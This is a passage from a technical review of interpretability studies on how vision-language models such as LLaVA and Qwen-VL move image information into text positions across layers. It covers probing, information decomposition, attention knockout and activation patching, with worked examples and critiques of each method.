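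The evidence for the joining stage is weaker than the label suggests. Suppose that replacing "show" with "feature" adds the same vector $\delta$ to the last token's hidden state for every photograph. The probe's scores become

$$W(h + \delta) + b = (Wh + b) + W\delta$$

so every photograph gets the same additions to its breed scores. If $W\delta$ happens to favour poodles, the probe will start calling other dogs poodles, and its accuracy will fall. Yet in this case the wording and the image have not interacted at all. They have only been added together. Retraining the probe on the new wording, or subtracting the average shift, would distinguish this from a real interaction. The stable early layers are open to a similar doubt, since a probe that is not yet very accurate has less accuracy to lose.

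Yu and Lee attribute the different split in Qwen2-VL to the architecture of its language model. As evidence, they found that LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B has nearly the same stages as LLaVA-1.5. The two models have similar backbones, but LLaVA-NeXT has about four times as many image tokens and different training data, so these two factors are unlikely to explain Qwen2-VL's split on their own. However, Qwen2-VL also has its own tokenizer, training corpus and way of handling image resolution, and a comparison with only one such model can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the architecture.

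### Wrong answers despite the right information

*Encoded but Unused* estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when its image tokens contain the right one. The researchers took 6,074 photographs with labelled objects and asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, material or shape.

Their probe starts from logit-lens rankings. For each image token inside the object's outline, it calculates the share of competing options that rank below the correct one. If "red" ranks above eight of the ten other colours for a patch of a traffic light, that patch scores 0.8. The probe condenses the scores of all the patches into one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses the numbers from every layer to determine whether evidence for "red" is present. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself. The best combination reached a ROC-AUC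 of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe can be wrong in either direction, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each picture and counted how often the probe then failed to find the evidence:

$$\text{share with evidence} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{not found} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{not found after adding noise} \mid \text{error})}$$

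For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that this share rose to about 69% with noise, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The bound assumes that when evidence is truly missing, the probe fails to find it at least as often as it does in the noisy pictures. A probe that partly relies on what is typical would violate this assumption. For example, "red" might rank highly for the image tokens of a fire engine because fire engines are usually red, even if the model had not encoded the colour of this one. The ROC-AUC figures also cover all the test pictures, including those a model gets wrong, which are probably harder for the probe as well.

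A further experiment supports the diagnosis without relying on that assumption. The researchers increased attention from the text tokens to the object's patches at every layer, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probe detects usable information. But most errors in the first group remained, so increasing attention to the right patches is often not enough. Some of the corrections in the second group may involve evidence that the probe missed.

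*Encoded but Unused* found no common layer at which the evidence appears. In Qwen, evidence for materials was strong in the early layers, while evidence for colours and objects rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, evidence for objects increased more gradually. These scores come from the logit lens, so a late rise may again be an artefact of the lens.

### Comparing neighbourhoods

A similarity measure needs no labels. It can test whether a model arranges a set of pictures in the same way as their captions, even if the two sets of hidden states lie far apart. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, use a measure called the *information imbalance*. For each of $N$ examples, they find its nearest neighbour among the image states, then look up how close that same neighbour is among the text states. If it is also the nearest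 there, its rank is 1. With $r_i$ for the rank found for example $i$,

$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Suppose there are four pictures, each with a caption:

| Picture | Nearest by image | Its rank by caption | Nearest by caption | Its rank by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog | Black dog | 1 | Black dog | 1 |
| Black dog | Brown dog | 1 | Brown dog | 1 |
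| Horse | Brown dog | 2 | Black dog | 3 |
| Car | Horse | 1 | Horse | 1 |

The ranks in the third column add up to 5, so the imbalance from image to text is 2/16 × 5 = 0.625. From text to image, the ranks add up to 6, which gives 0.75. Unrelated arrangements would give about 1. Perfect agreement gives 2/N, which is 0.5 in this small example but almost zero for the 3,000 prompts that Palacios and colleagues took from most of their datasets.

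The two directions can differ because one set of states may capture more information than the other. Suppose the text states separate dog breeds and the image states separate only species. Two pictures whose text states are close will then also have close image states, but two pictures with close image states may show different breeds and have text states that are further apart.

Palacios and colleagues applied the measure to the last token. They gave each model a question with an image, then the same question with a caption in place of the image. After visual instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow instructions about images, the two versions were most alike in a band of intermediate layers. The table gives these bands, with relative depth in brackets, beside two other measurements on the last token:

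| Model | Image and caption align | Label overlap peaks | Probe levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6–13 (0.19–0.41) | 12 (0.38) | 14 (0.44) |
| InternVL2-8B | 8–13 (0.25–0.41) | 16 (0.50) | 16 (0.50) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 16–22 (0.44–0.61) | 20 (0.56) | 20 (0.56) |

*Label overlap* is the share of an example's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to the same class. The researchers turned seven image-classification datasets into multiple-choice questions with ten options and shuffled the letters, so "dog" might be option A for one picture and option F for the next. In LLaVA, label overlap rose to about 0.9 at layer 12, so the last token's hidden states were clustered by what the pictures showed. In later layers it fell below 0.4, as the states regrouped by the letter of the correct answer.

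The probe in the last column had to pick the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from four other benchmarks. At the layers shown, its accuracy levelled off at roughly the full model's accuracy. The logit lens reached that level only in later layers. In LLaVA, a weighted sum can thus extract the answer from the last token at layer 14, but the model needs further layers to turn it into the right output word. This fits the results of Yu and Lee, who placed reasoning about the answer in layers 12 to 15 of the same model and decoding of the answer in later layers. Palacios and colleagues also found that removing image information did the most damage in intermediate layers.

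The alignment bands need more caution because both versions of a prompt contain the same question. Two prompts that ask about colour could therefore be neighbours in both sets whatever their pictures show. Comparing each model before and after instruction tuning partly controls for this, because the questions stayed the same while the imbalance fell. In LLaVA, for example, the imbalance fell by at least 85% in layers 6 to 16. But tuning may also have changed how strongly the question influences the last token.

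A test on LLaVA's image positions produced a different result. The researchers averaged the last 173 of the 576 image tokens, compared them with averaged caption tokens, and took the mean of the two directions. They did this for every pairing of early, middle and late layers. Each row below covers image tokens from one block of layers, and each range runs from the lowest to the highest imbalance across the three blocks of caption tokens:

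| Image-token layers | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Early (1–5) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.36–0.44 |
| Middle (6–17) | 0.44–0.52 | 0.29–0.38 |
| Late (18–32) | 0.13–0.22 | 0.14–0.23 |

When the image and caption tokens came from the same block, the imbalance after tuning was 0.44 in the early layers, 0.33 in the middle and 0.14 in the late ones.

So LLaVA's image tokens match the captions best in the late layers, and they already did so before instruction tuning. The intermediate bands describe the last token, where the model assembles its answer, not the image positions. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens resemble words in context from the input onward. This seems to conflict with the late match, but LatentLens matches individual patches with words, whereas the imbalance compares whole pictures with whole captions. The last 173 tokens cover roughly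 the bottom third of a picture. They can gather information about the rest from earlier image tokens, but this may take many layers, so their average might describe the full scene only late in the network.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Similarity does not reveal whether an answer depends on the image, the question or both. *Mutual information*, written $I(X;Y)$, is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. *Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources provide about an answer into four parts. With $V$ for the visual source and $L$ for the language source,

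$$I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$$I(V;Y) = R + U_V, \qquad I(L;Y) = R + U_L$$

Redundant information, $R$, is available from either source. The unique parts, $U_V$ and $U_L$, are each available from only one source. Synergistic information, $S$, is available only from the two together.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog or a cat with equal probability, a caption in the prompt names the animal, and the question is which animal it is. The photograph alone provides 1 bit of information about the answer, and so does the caption. Together they still provide only 1 bit, so all of it is redundant.

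Now suppose there is no caption, and a coin toss decides whether the question is "Is this a dog?" or "Is this a cat?" The answer is "yes" if the question matches the photograph. Someone who sees only the photograph or only the question can do no better than guess, but someone who sees both knows the answer. This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which the answer depends on whether two inputs match, and its 1 bit of information is entirely synergistic.

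Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, applied the decomposition to six types of question from GQA, a dataset about everyday scenes. At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, they used the average hidden state of the image tokens as one source and that of the question tokens as the other. They compressed both averages, transformed them to follow a Gaussian distribution, and calculated the four parts from correlations.

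Vision-unique information peaked in the first layer or two and then declined. Language-unique information reached a low point around layer 13, rose steeply from about layer 19, and made up about 82% of the total in the last layer. The researchers call this *modal transduction*, meaning that the model moves visual evidence into its language representations and makes the decision there.

Some of their numbers are inconsistent. The abstract puts synergy below 2%, but the paper's final-layer figures give 2.5% to 11%, depending on the question type. The formula for redundancy takes the smaller of $I(V;Y)$ and $I(L;Y)$, which forces at least one of the unique parts to be zero, yet both are positive for most question types. The totals, 14 to 32 bits, are also very large. If 900 questions all had different answers, identifying one would take only 9.8 bits. Wu, Zhang and Zhou advise caution about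 the absolute values and rely on the trends, which were very similar in the two models.

### A larger study finds more synergy

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied 26 models on four multiple-choice datasets and found that synergy matters a great deal. They decomposed the information that the image and text vectors at the input provide about the model's choice among the options. To see what the model would choose from the image or text alone, they replaced the other with random noise of similar scale.

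Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not there. On both, models with more synergy tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75. They also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. On medical questions and on Reefknot, a test of relations between objects, synergy was lower and language-unique information was higher. Synergy also differed between model families. On MMBench, where four answer options allow at most 2 bits, it was 1.11 bits in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 bits in Gemma3-4B.

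Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens to repeat the analysis at each layer of six models, leaving out two for which the lens gave no meaningful predictions before the end. The models they analyzed mostly went through three phases. Information about the answer emerged in the middle-to-late layers, language-unique information then built up to a peak in the second-to-last layer, and synergy jumped in the final layer as language-unique information dropped.

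This analysis uses the same image and text input vectors throughout and only the prediction changes, so it doesn't show that image and text merge in the final layer. In LLaVA, the probe of Palacios and colleagues could extract answers from the last token at layer 14, well before the logit lens could. The three phases may therefore largely reflect how the model turns the answer into an output word.

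Xiu and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 and saved versions during training. Synergy stayed low during the first stage, which trains only the connector. It rose once visual instruction tuning began, and they conclude that the model learns fusion in this second stage. The smaller imbalance that Palacios and colleagues found after instruction tuning is consistent with this. However, the method could exaggerate the contrast between stages, because when a model gives the listed options too little total probability, the researchers replace its prediction with equal probabilities, which carry no information. A model that has not yet learned to answer with a letter could therefore show no synergy even if its layers already combined the image and the question.

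### Why the two studies disagree

The dog-or-cat question suggests one explanation. At the input, the image tokens contain the animal and the question's tokens contain the question, so the 1 bit about the answer is synergistic. Suppose attention then copies the animal into the question's tokens. These now contain everything needed to answer, while the image tokens alone still reveal nothing about whether it is "yes" or "no". The same bit has become language-unique:

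| Source of the measurement | $R$ | $U_V$ | $U_L$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden states after transfer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Xiu and colleagues measure synergy from the input vectors, while Wu, Zhang and Zhou measure it from the hidden states at each layer. A model that combines its inputs perfectly could therefore score high on synergy in one study and near zero in the other.

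This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wu, Zhang and Zhou should then have found high synergy in the earliest layers, before much transfer had taken place. They report that synergy stayed under 15% of the total at every layer. A likely reason is their estimator, which uses a Gaussian formula based only on correlations. For example, if dog and cat are coded as +1 and −1, the two questions are coded the same way, and the answer is the product of the two numbers, then each number has zero correlation with the answer and with the other number. The formula therefore gives an estimate of zero information, although the two numbers together determine the answer completely. This kind of estimator can detect some forms of synergy, but it misses the exclusive-or pattern that many visual questions resemble.

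The estimator used by Xiu and colleagues trains neural networks and can in principle capture such patterns, but in checks on four models, changing how the input vectors were summarised left most of the results identical to three decimal places. This suggests that the values depend mainly on how the model's choices change when noise replaces the image or the text. If so, their synergy reflects the model's behaviour more than what its hidden states contain. The studies also use different tasks and targets, so their disagreement over synergy is not evidence that LLaVA fails to combine image and text.

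### Is late language-unique information visual?

In the second row of the dog-or-cat table, the bit is called language-unique because it sits in the question's tokens, even though it came from the image. Wu, Zhang and Zhou believe that much of the 82% in LLaVA arose this way. They tested the idea by blocking information from flowing from the image tokens to the question's tokens in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that visual information would stay at the image positions, which would raise vision-unique information, synergy and the total.

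Vision-unique information, synergy and the total all rose for two of the six question types. For questions about spatial relations, they rose by 18%, 26% and 9% respectively. But language-unique information also grew, from 21.5 to 23.1 bits, and its share of the total fell only slightly, from 92.6% to 91.8%. If the block worked, the question's tokens had no access to the image, because apart from the image, only the system prompt comes before them. Their language-unique information must then have come from errors in the estimate or from the question itself. For example, "Is the lamp to the left or the right of the sofa?" already narrows the answer to two words.

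The paper describes the block as stopping image tokens from attending to question tokens, which the causal mask already prevents. If the researchers implemented it as described, the model's processing did not change and the differences are noise from refitting the estimator. Either way, the experiment does not show that the late language-unique information in LLaVA is visual.

Experiments in which the question could not reveal the answer provide better evidence of visual information at text positions. Yu and Lee used the same question for every dog, so the breed that their probes found at the last token must have come from the photograph. In their label-overlap test, Palacios and colleagues listed the same ten classes in every prompt for a dataset, so only the picture determined which was correct. By layer 12, a relative depth of 0.38, LLaVA's last-token representations grouped the pictures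 by class, which shows that visual information had reached that position. Neither test shows whether the information came directly from the image tokens or through the question.

A decomposition could make the same separation by measuring $I(H_L; Y \mid Q)$, the information that the hidden state $H_L$ of the question's tokens provides about the answer $Y$ beyond the question's wording $Q$. In the dog-or-cat example, this is 0 before transfer and 1 bit afterwards, so visual information would reach these tokens at the layer where the value rises.

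## Removing image information layer by layer

Probes can pick up image information that a model never uses. To find out what the answer depends on, researchers remove image information at chosen layers and measure how much worse the answer becomes. The three main methods each remove something different.

### Blocking, zeroing and skipping

*Attention knockout* blocks attention from one set of positions to another. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from research on text-only models. To stop the question from taking in the image, they add a rule to the causal mask at the chosen layers:

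$$M_{s,t} = -\infty \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in the question and every } t \text{ in the image}$$

Suppose that at layer 10, the attention scores from "dog" are 2 for a patch of fur, 1 for a word in the system prompt and 1 for "dog" itself. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. With the block, the weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the colour of the fur can't reach "dog" at this layer. The image tokens keep their hidden states, and "dog" can still pick up the colour at any layer without a block.

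The block also increases the weights on the remaining positions, because the weights must still add up to one. In the example, the two text positions now have more than twice their normal influence. Fan and colleagues saw this kind of shift when they removed LLaVA-1.5's attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention but are almost the same for every image. The attention moved to similar tokens in the system prompt, and the model's average benchmark score stayed at about 53.

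*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses zeroing, which replaces the hidden states of all the image tokens with zeros at one layer. Later layers cannot restore what the image tokens contained, so the only image information that survives is what attention has already copied to text positions.

However, a zeroed image token still receives attention. In LLaVA-1.5's backbone, a hidden state of zeros produces a key and a value of zeros. The attention score is then 0, and since *e*⁰ = 1, the position still gets some weight. Suppose "dog" can attend to 576 zeroed image tokens and two text positions with scores of 1. The text positions contribute 2.72 each to the softmax total and the image tokens contribute 1 each, or 576 in total, so about 99% of the attention goes to the zeroed tokens. Real attention heads often give some text positions much higher scores, which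 makes the effect smaller. But the model was never trained on inputs with a block of 576 zeroed positions.

*Layer skipping* carries the image tokens unchanged past a range of layers, while the text tokens go through every layer. Palacios and colleagues copy each image token's hidden state from the start of the range to the end and block attention from text to image in between. After the range, the text tokens can attend to the image tokens again.

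| Intervention | What it destroys | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Transfer along the chosen route at the chosen layers | The image tokens, other routes and other layers |
| Zeroing | Everything in the image tokens from that layer on | Image information already in the text tokens |
| Layer skipping | Processing of the image tokens, and transfer from them, within the range | The image tokens as they were before the range |

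Researchers can also delete the image tokens from a chosen layer onward. As with zeroing, later layers then can't access the image, but deletion leaves no empty positions that could receive attention.

### Two drops in LLaVA-1.5

Zhang and colleagues used attention knockout on four LLaVA models: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 and an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3. They chose six question types from GQA, averaging 920 questions each, and kept only questions that a model answered correctly.

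Their measure is the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer, where $p_1$ is the probability before the block and $p_2$ the probability after it:

$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100$$

If the model gives "wood" a probability of 0.80 and the block reduces it to 0.32, the change is (0.32 − 0.80)/0.80 × 100 = −60%. A fall from 0.80 to 0.63 is a change of about −21%.

For each layer, they blocked a route in a window of nine layers centred on it. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers, blocking attention from the question to the image caused two separate drops. The first, at about layers 0 to 4, averaged 60% across the six types. The second came around layer 10 and varied more:

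| Type | Example from GQA | Drop near layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | About 21% on average for these four types |
| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | |
| Choose a relation | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | |
| Query an attribute | In which part of the image is the dog? | |
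| Compare attributes | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Smaller |
| Logical question about objects | Are there either women or men that are running? | Smaller |

Blocking the last token's attention to the question lowered the answer's probability most in the middle layers, by up to about 30%. Blocking its attention to the image made almost no difference, apart from a slight effect on questions about where an object is. In this model, the last token therefore seems to rely on image information that reaches it through the text, and the order of the drops fits this.

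Zhang and colleagues blocked smaller groups of tokens to see where in the question the information went. For a question such as "wood or metal?", the second transfer went mainly to the correct option and hardly at all to the wrong one. In later layers, blocking the last token's attention to the correct option lowered the answer's probability, while blocking its attention to the wrong option raised it. The options mattered less in questions about relations, where they usually come in the middle of the sentence and the causal mask prevents them from drawing on the words that follow.

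They also divided the image into patches that showed the objects in the question and background patches. Blocking the background patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model first gives the question a general impression of the scene, then adds details of the relevant objects. The second step is well supported, but the first is less certain because blocking hundreds of background patches also redirects much more attention than blocking a few object patches.

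The early drop was weaker in the other models. It was considerably smaller in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and the Llama 3 model had only one visible drop. Even in that model, background patches mattered more in the lower layers and object patches mattered more in the layers that followed.

### What a nine-layer window can locate

A window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14, a relative depth of 0.15 to 0.35 in the 40-layer model. So the drop "around layer 10" could come from any of these layers or from several together.

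If all the transfer takes place at layer 6, the graph shows a drop that is correctly centred on that layer but nine layers wide, because every window centred on layers 2 to 10 includes layer 6. If layers 5 and 9 can each transfer the colour on their own, blocking only one of them has no effect. The probability falls only when a window includes both, which happens for windows centred on layers 5 to 9. The graph then has its lowest point around layer 7, where no transfer takes place.

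Smaller windows are more precise but miss this kind of backup. Zhang and colleagues tried windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 15 layers on the attribute questions. Both drops appeared at every size, so the nine-layer window probably did not create the two stages. But the drops deepened and merged as the windows grew. Because the size of a drop depends on the window, the 60% is not the share of visual information that moves in the first layers.

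### Zeroing the image tokens

Song and colleagues looked for the layer after which a model no longer needs its image tokens. They zeroed the tokens at different layers in seven models, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered everyday photographs, pictures taken by blind people, text in images, scanned documents and questions that need outside knowledge.

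Zeroing out image information in the shallow layers greatly reduced accuracy, especially at a few specific layers. Doing so after layers 18 to 20, about 56% to 63% of the way through a 32-layer model, left accuracy mostly stable. By then, the text positions seem to contain most of the visual information needed for a short answer.

An earlier result from Zhang and colleagues supports this without the complication of zero vectors. They deleted the image tokens from the last 20 of the 40 layers in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy on six datasets didn't change, and the model ran about 40% faster.

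In a second test, Song and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL answer from an intermediate layer. Accuracy was close to zero before layer 18 and rose noticeably after it, which they take as evidence that fusion is complete at about that depth. But the test is a form of the logit lens, which detected answers later than a linear probe did in the experiments by Palacios and colleagues. It therefore gives a late estimate of readout and doesn't measure when the image information reached the question.

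### The "review" near layer 29

Song and colleagues found that accuracy fell again in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA when they zeroed the image tokens at a late layer, such as layer 29. They call this a *review* and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering.

They support this with the *Hellinger distance*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

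$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

Song and colleagues measured the distance between each layer's distribution of attention over the image tokens and the final layer's, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, the distance was small for several layers and rose again at layer 29. In the two Qwen models, it stayed small after layer 24. The attention pattern in the LLaVA models changes near the end, but this doesn't show that the answer depends on the change.

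The accuracy results have a more basic problem. If the model needed to look at the image again at layer 29, zeroing the image tokens at layer 25 should reduce accuracy just as much, because the tokens would still be missing the image information at layer 29. Yet zeroing them at those earlier layers left accuracy stable. This objection would not hold if the researchers had restored the original tokens after each zeroed layer, but they describe a model in which each layer passes its hidden states to the next.

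Palacios and colleagues provide a better test. They made LLaVA-1.5's image tokens skip five consecutive layers at a time, which also stopped the text from attending to the image in those layers. Skipping layers near the end of the network did not affect performance on their six benchmarks, two of which, GQA and VQAv2, Song and colleagues also used. The zeros therefore probably caused the late drop, although it is unclear why they would disturb layer 29 more than layer 25.

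The same doubt applies to the sharp drops in accuracy at particular shallow layers. If removal is permanent, zeroing at a later layer should never reduce accuracy more than zeroing at an earlier one, so isolated drops cannot simply mark the layers where fusion takes place. The broader finding is safer, because if accuracy holds up despite both the loss of the image and the disturbance from the zeros, the model depended little on the image tokens from that point on.

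### Longer answers need the image for longer

Layers 18 to 20 are not a general limit. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, deleted all the image tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers of eight newer models. They asked the models to describe their reasoning briefly before answering, and the deletion applied to every word of the response. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, show how much the task matters:

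| Layers without the image | Relative depth at removal | WeMath (mathematics) | LogicVista (logic) | MMStar (general) | HallusionBench (illusions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3 | 50.9 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| Last 5 | 0.86 | 73.1 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 73.5 |
| Last 10 | 0.72 | 70.5 | 40.0 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| Last 15 | 0.58 | 52.1 | 26.1 | 57.2 | 68.9 |

Removing the image at a relative depth of 0.58 lowered scores by 20 points in mathematics but only 5 on yes-or-no questions about illusions. In Qwen3-VL-32B, removing the image from just the last 15 of the backbone's 64 layers reduced the WeMath score from 74.3 to 53.9.

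A likely reason is that these models use the image tokens again while generating a response. In another experiment, Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the image tokens from every layer partway through the response. Deleting them after 50 generated tokens reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's WeMath score to 64.6, compared with 71.7 when they were deleted after 200. A test that scores a one-word answer measures only what the model needs at the end of the prompt. In a worked solution, a later step may require a length or an angle that is not yet encoded in any text token.

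### Skipping layers for image tokens

The experiments so far remove the image from some depth onward. Palacios and colleagues also did the reverse, holding the image tokens back from the early layers and then letting them in. They used 2,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and normalised the scores:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score after intervention} - \text{score without image}}{\text{full score} - \text{score without image}}$$

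A normalised score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the model does no better than it would without image information. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scores 61.9 on GQA with images and 39.1 without them, so a normalised score of 0.9 corresponds to 39.1 + 0.9 × 22.8 = 59.6, a loss of 2.3 points.

Skipping the first six layers kept the average above 0.9 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B. When the researchers extended the skipped range to around half of the network, performance fell to the level of a model with no image. Fan and colleagues also found that image tokens could skip the first six layers with little or no loss on general tasks. This fits the evidence from LatentLens that image tokens enter the backbone already resembling text from its middle layers. (Text tokens can't skip the early layers in the same way without a collapse in performance.)

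The five-layer windows show where skipping did the most harm:

| Model | Most damaging window | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Near layer 8 of 32 | 0.25 |
| InternVL2-8B | Near layer 12 of 32 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | Near layer 16 of 36 | 0.44 |

Palacios and colleagues compared skipping layers for the image tokens with attention knockout alone, to separate processing of the image from its transfer to the text. In LLaVA, the two interventions did damage at about the same depths. In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking attention from the text to the image at layers 6 to 12 did no harm, but skipping those layers for the image tokens did a lot of harm. The backbone must therefore be processing the image tokens usefully in those layers before the text tokens need to attend to them, which attention knockout alone would not reveal.

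### Do the earliest layers matter?

Zhang and colleagues found their largest drop in the first few layers, where Palacios and colleagues could remove the image with little loss. The two studies agree much better about the layers after that. Zhang's second drop matches Palacios's most damaging window, since layer 10 of the 40-layer LLaVA and layer 8 of the 32-layer version both have a relative depth of 0.25.

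Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, provide a third set of results, from a much larger model, InternVL2-76B. They had it describe 80 photographs with and without attention knockout, and used a language model as a judge to compare the objects in the two descriptions of each photograph. They scored the overlap with F1, which falls when objects go missing or invented ones appear. Even a nearly unaffected description scored only about 0.8, because the judge was inconsistent about what to count as an object.

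When the model could access the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of its layers, F1 was still between 0.75 and 0.81. It therefore didn't need access in the first 20 layers, even though its generated tokens attended most to the image there, particularly in layers 0 to 5. Heavy attention to the image is thus a poor indicator of where the answer depends on it. *DeepInsert* (2025) reports similarly high attention to the image in the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

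When Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention from the prompt's text to the image at every layer, F1 was 0, and the model typically replied that it could not describe images, even though the words it was generating could still attend to the image directly. When they blocked only that direct access, F1 was 0.4, and the descriptions kept the main objects but lost details such as a tube of toothpaste.

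The studies probably disagree about the early layers partly because one measured probability and the other measured performance. Suppose a block reduces the probability of "wood", the correct answer, from 0.80 to 0.32 and raises that of "metal" from 0.10 to 0.25, with the rest spread over many other words. The probability of the correct answer has fallen by 60%, but the model still answers "wood". The same average drop could also occur if the probability of three in five correct answers fell to zero and the others stayed the same, which would greatly reduce accuracy.

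The choice of questions widens the gap. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly, so a disturbance could make answers wrong but there were almost no wrong answers it could correct. Palacios and colleagues used benchmark questions without this selection, so some accidental corrections could offset the losses.

Model size explains less of the difference between the studies than it first appears to. Zhang and colleagues found the 60% drop in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and a smaller drop in the 7-billion-parameter version, which Palacios and colleagues feature most prominently. But Palacios and colleagues report similar results for the larger model. The studies also use different tasks, although both include GQA.

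The difference between windows and cumulative removal explains the conflicting results even less well. A window centred on layer 4 reaches layer 8 and could include some of the later transfer. But a window centred on layer 0 covers only layers 0 to 4, fewer than the six layers that Palacios and colleagues skipped. If both studies measure the same thing, removing more should not do less damage.

*LLaVA-Mini* (2025) reports that removing all the image tokens in early layers made LLaVA-1.5 perform much worse, and concludes that the text takes in the image in those layers. But if the tokens stayed absent from later layers, the result doesn't conflict with layer skipping. A model that depends on the image at layer 8 will fail if the image is permanently removed at layer 3, even if layers 3 to 7 do nothing useful with it.

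The redirected attention may also explain part of Zhang's first drop. Early layers attend heavily to the image, so blocking that attention shifts a lot of weight onto the text. Zhang and colleagues checked whether a few unusual patches were responsible by leaving out those with very long vectors, about 3 of the 576 per image, and the results were the same. This check does not rule out the explanation, because Fan and colleagues found that the tokens that become attention sinks inside the backbone are different from the long-vector tokens that the image encoder produces.

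A cleaner experiment would leave the attention weights unchanged and replace the image tokens' contribution in layers 0 to 4 with its average over many pictures. If the answer's probability still fell by 60%, the early layers would be transferring something specific to the picture. Measuring accuracy in the same run would show whether this drop changes the model's answer.

Current evidence suggests that most models can answer correctly when their earliest layers have no access to the image, but not when the layers at a relative depth of about 0.25 to 0.5 have none. Image information may still move in the earliest layers. Models can reroute information when researchers block a path, so a later layer may supply what an early one normally transfers.

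## Swapping activations between one image and another

Removing image information may cause a model to reach its answer in an unusual way, so *activation patching* replaces the information instead. Researchers run a model on two pictures with the same question, copy some hidden states from one run into the other, and check which picture the answer now fits.

Suppose one photograph shows a brown dog and another a black dog, and the question is "What colour is the dog?" For the brown dog, the model gives "black" a probability of 0.02. For the black dog, it gives 0.92. A researcher runs the brown dog again, but after layer 12 overwrites all its image tokens with those of the black dog. The remaining layers run normally, and the probability of "black" comes out at 0.74. The *restoration score* is the share of the full difference that the swap reproduces:

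$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{other image}} - P_{\text{original}}} = \frac{0.74 - 0.02}{0.92 - 0.02} = 0.8$$

A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and a score of 1 means it worked as well as showing the model the other photograph.

By swapping different groups of tokens at different depths, researchers can follow the colour through the model. Take a hypothetical 32-layer model whose last token picks up the colour at layer 22. On the text-mediated pathway, the colour first moves into the question at layer 10. The scores would then be:

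| Pathway | Tokens replaced | After layer 5 | After layer 15 | After layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-mediated | Image | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text-mediated | Question | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Text-mediated | Last | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Direct | Image | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct | Question | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct | Last | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two pathways differ at layer 15. If the question's tokens already contain "brown", a black dog at the image positions arrives too late.

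Swapping activations can locate information only if some tokens are left unswapped. In its case studies, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) replaces the hidden states of the whole sequence at one layer (12 in LLaVA-1.5, 18 in Qwen2-VL and 19 in InternVL) with those from a second picture. The original picture shows an object in an altered colour, and the second shows it in its usual colour. After the swap, the model answers with the usual colour. But the later layers then receive exactly what they would have received from the second picture, so the answer would change whichever layer was swapped.

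### Two pathways

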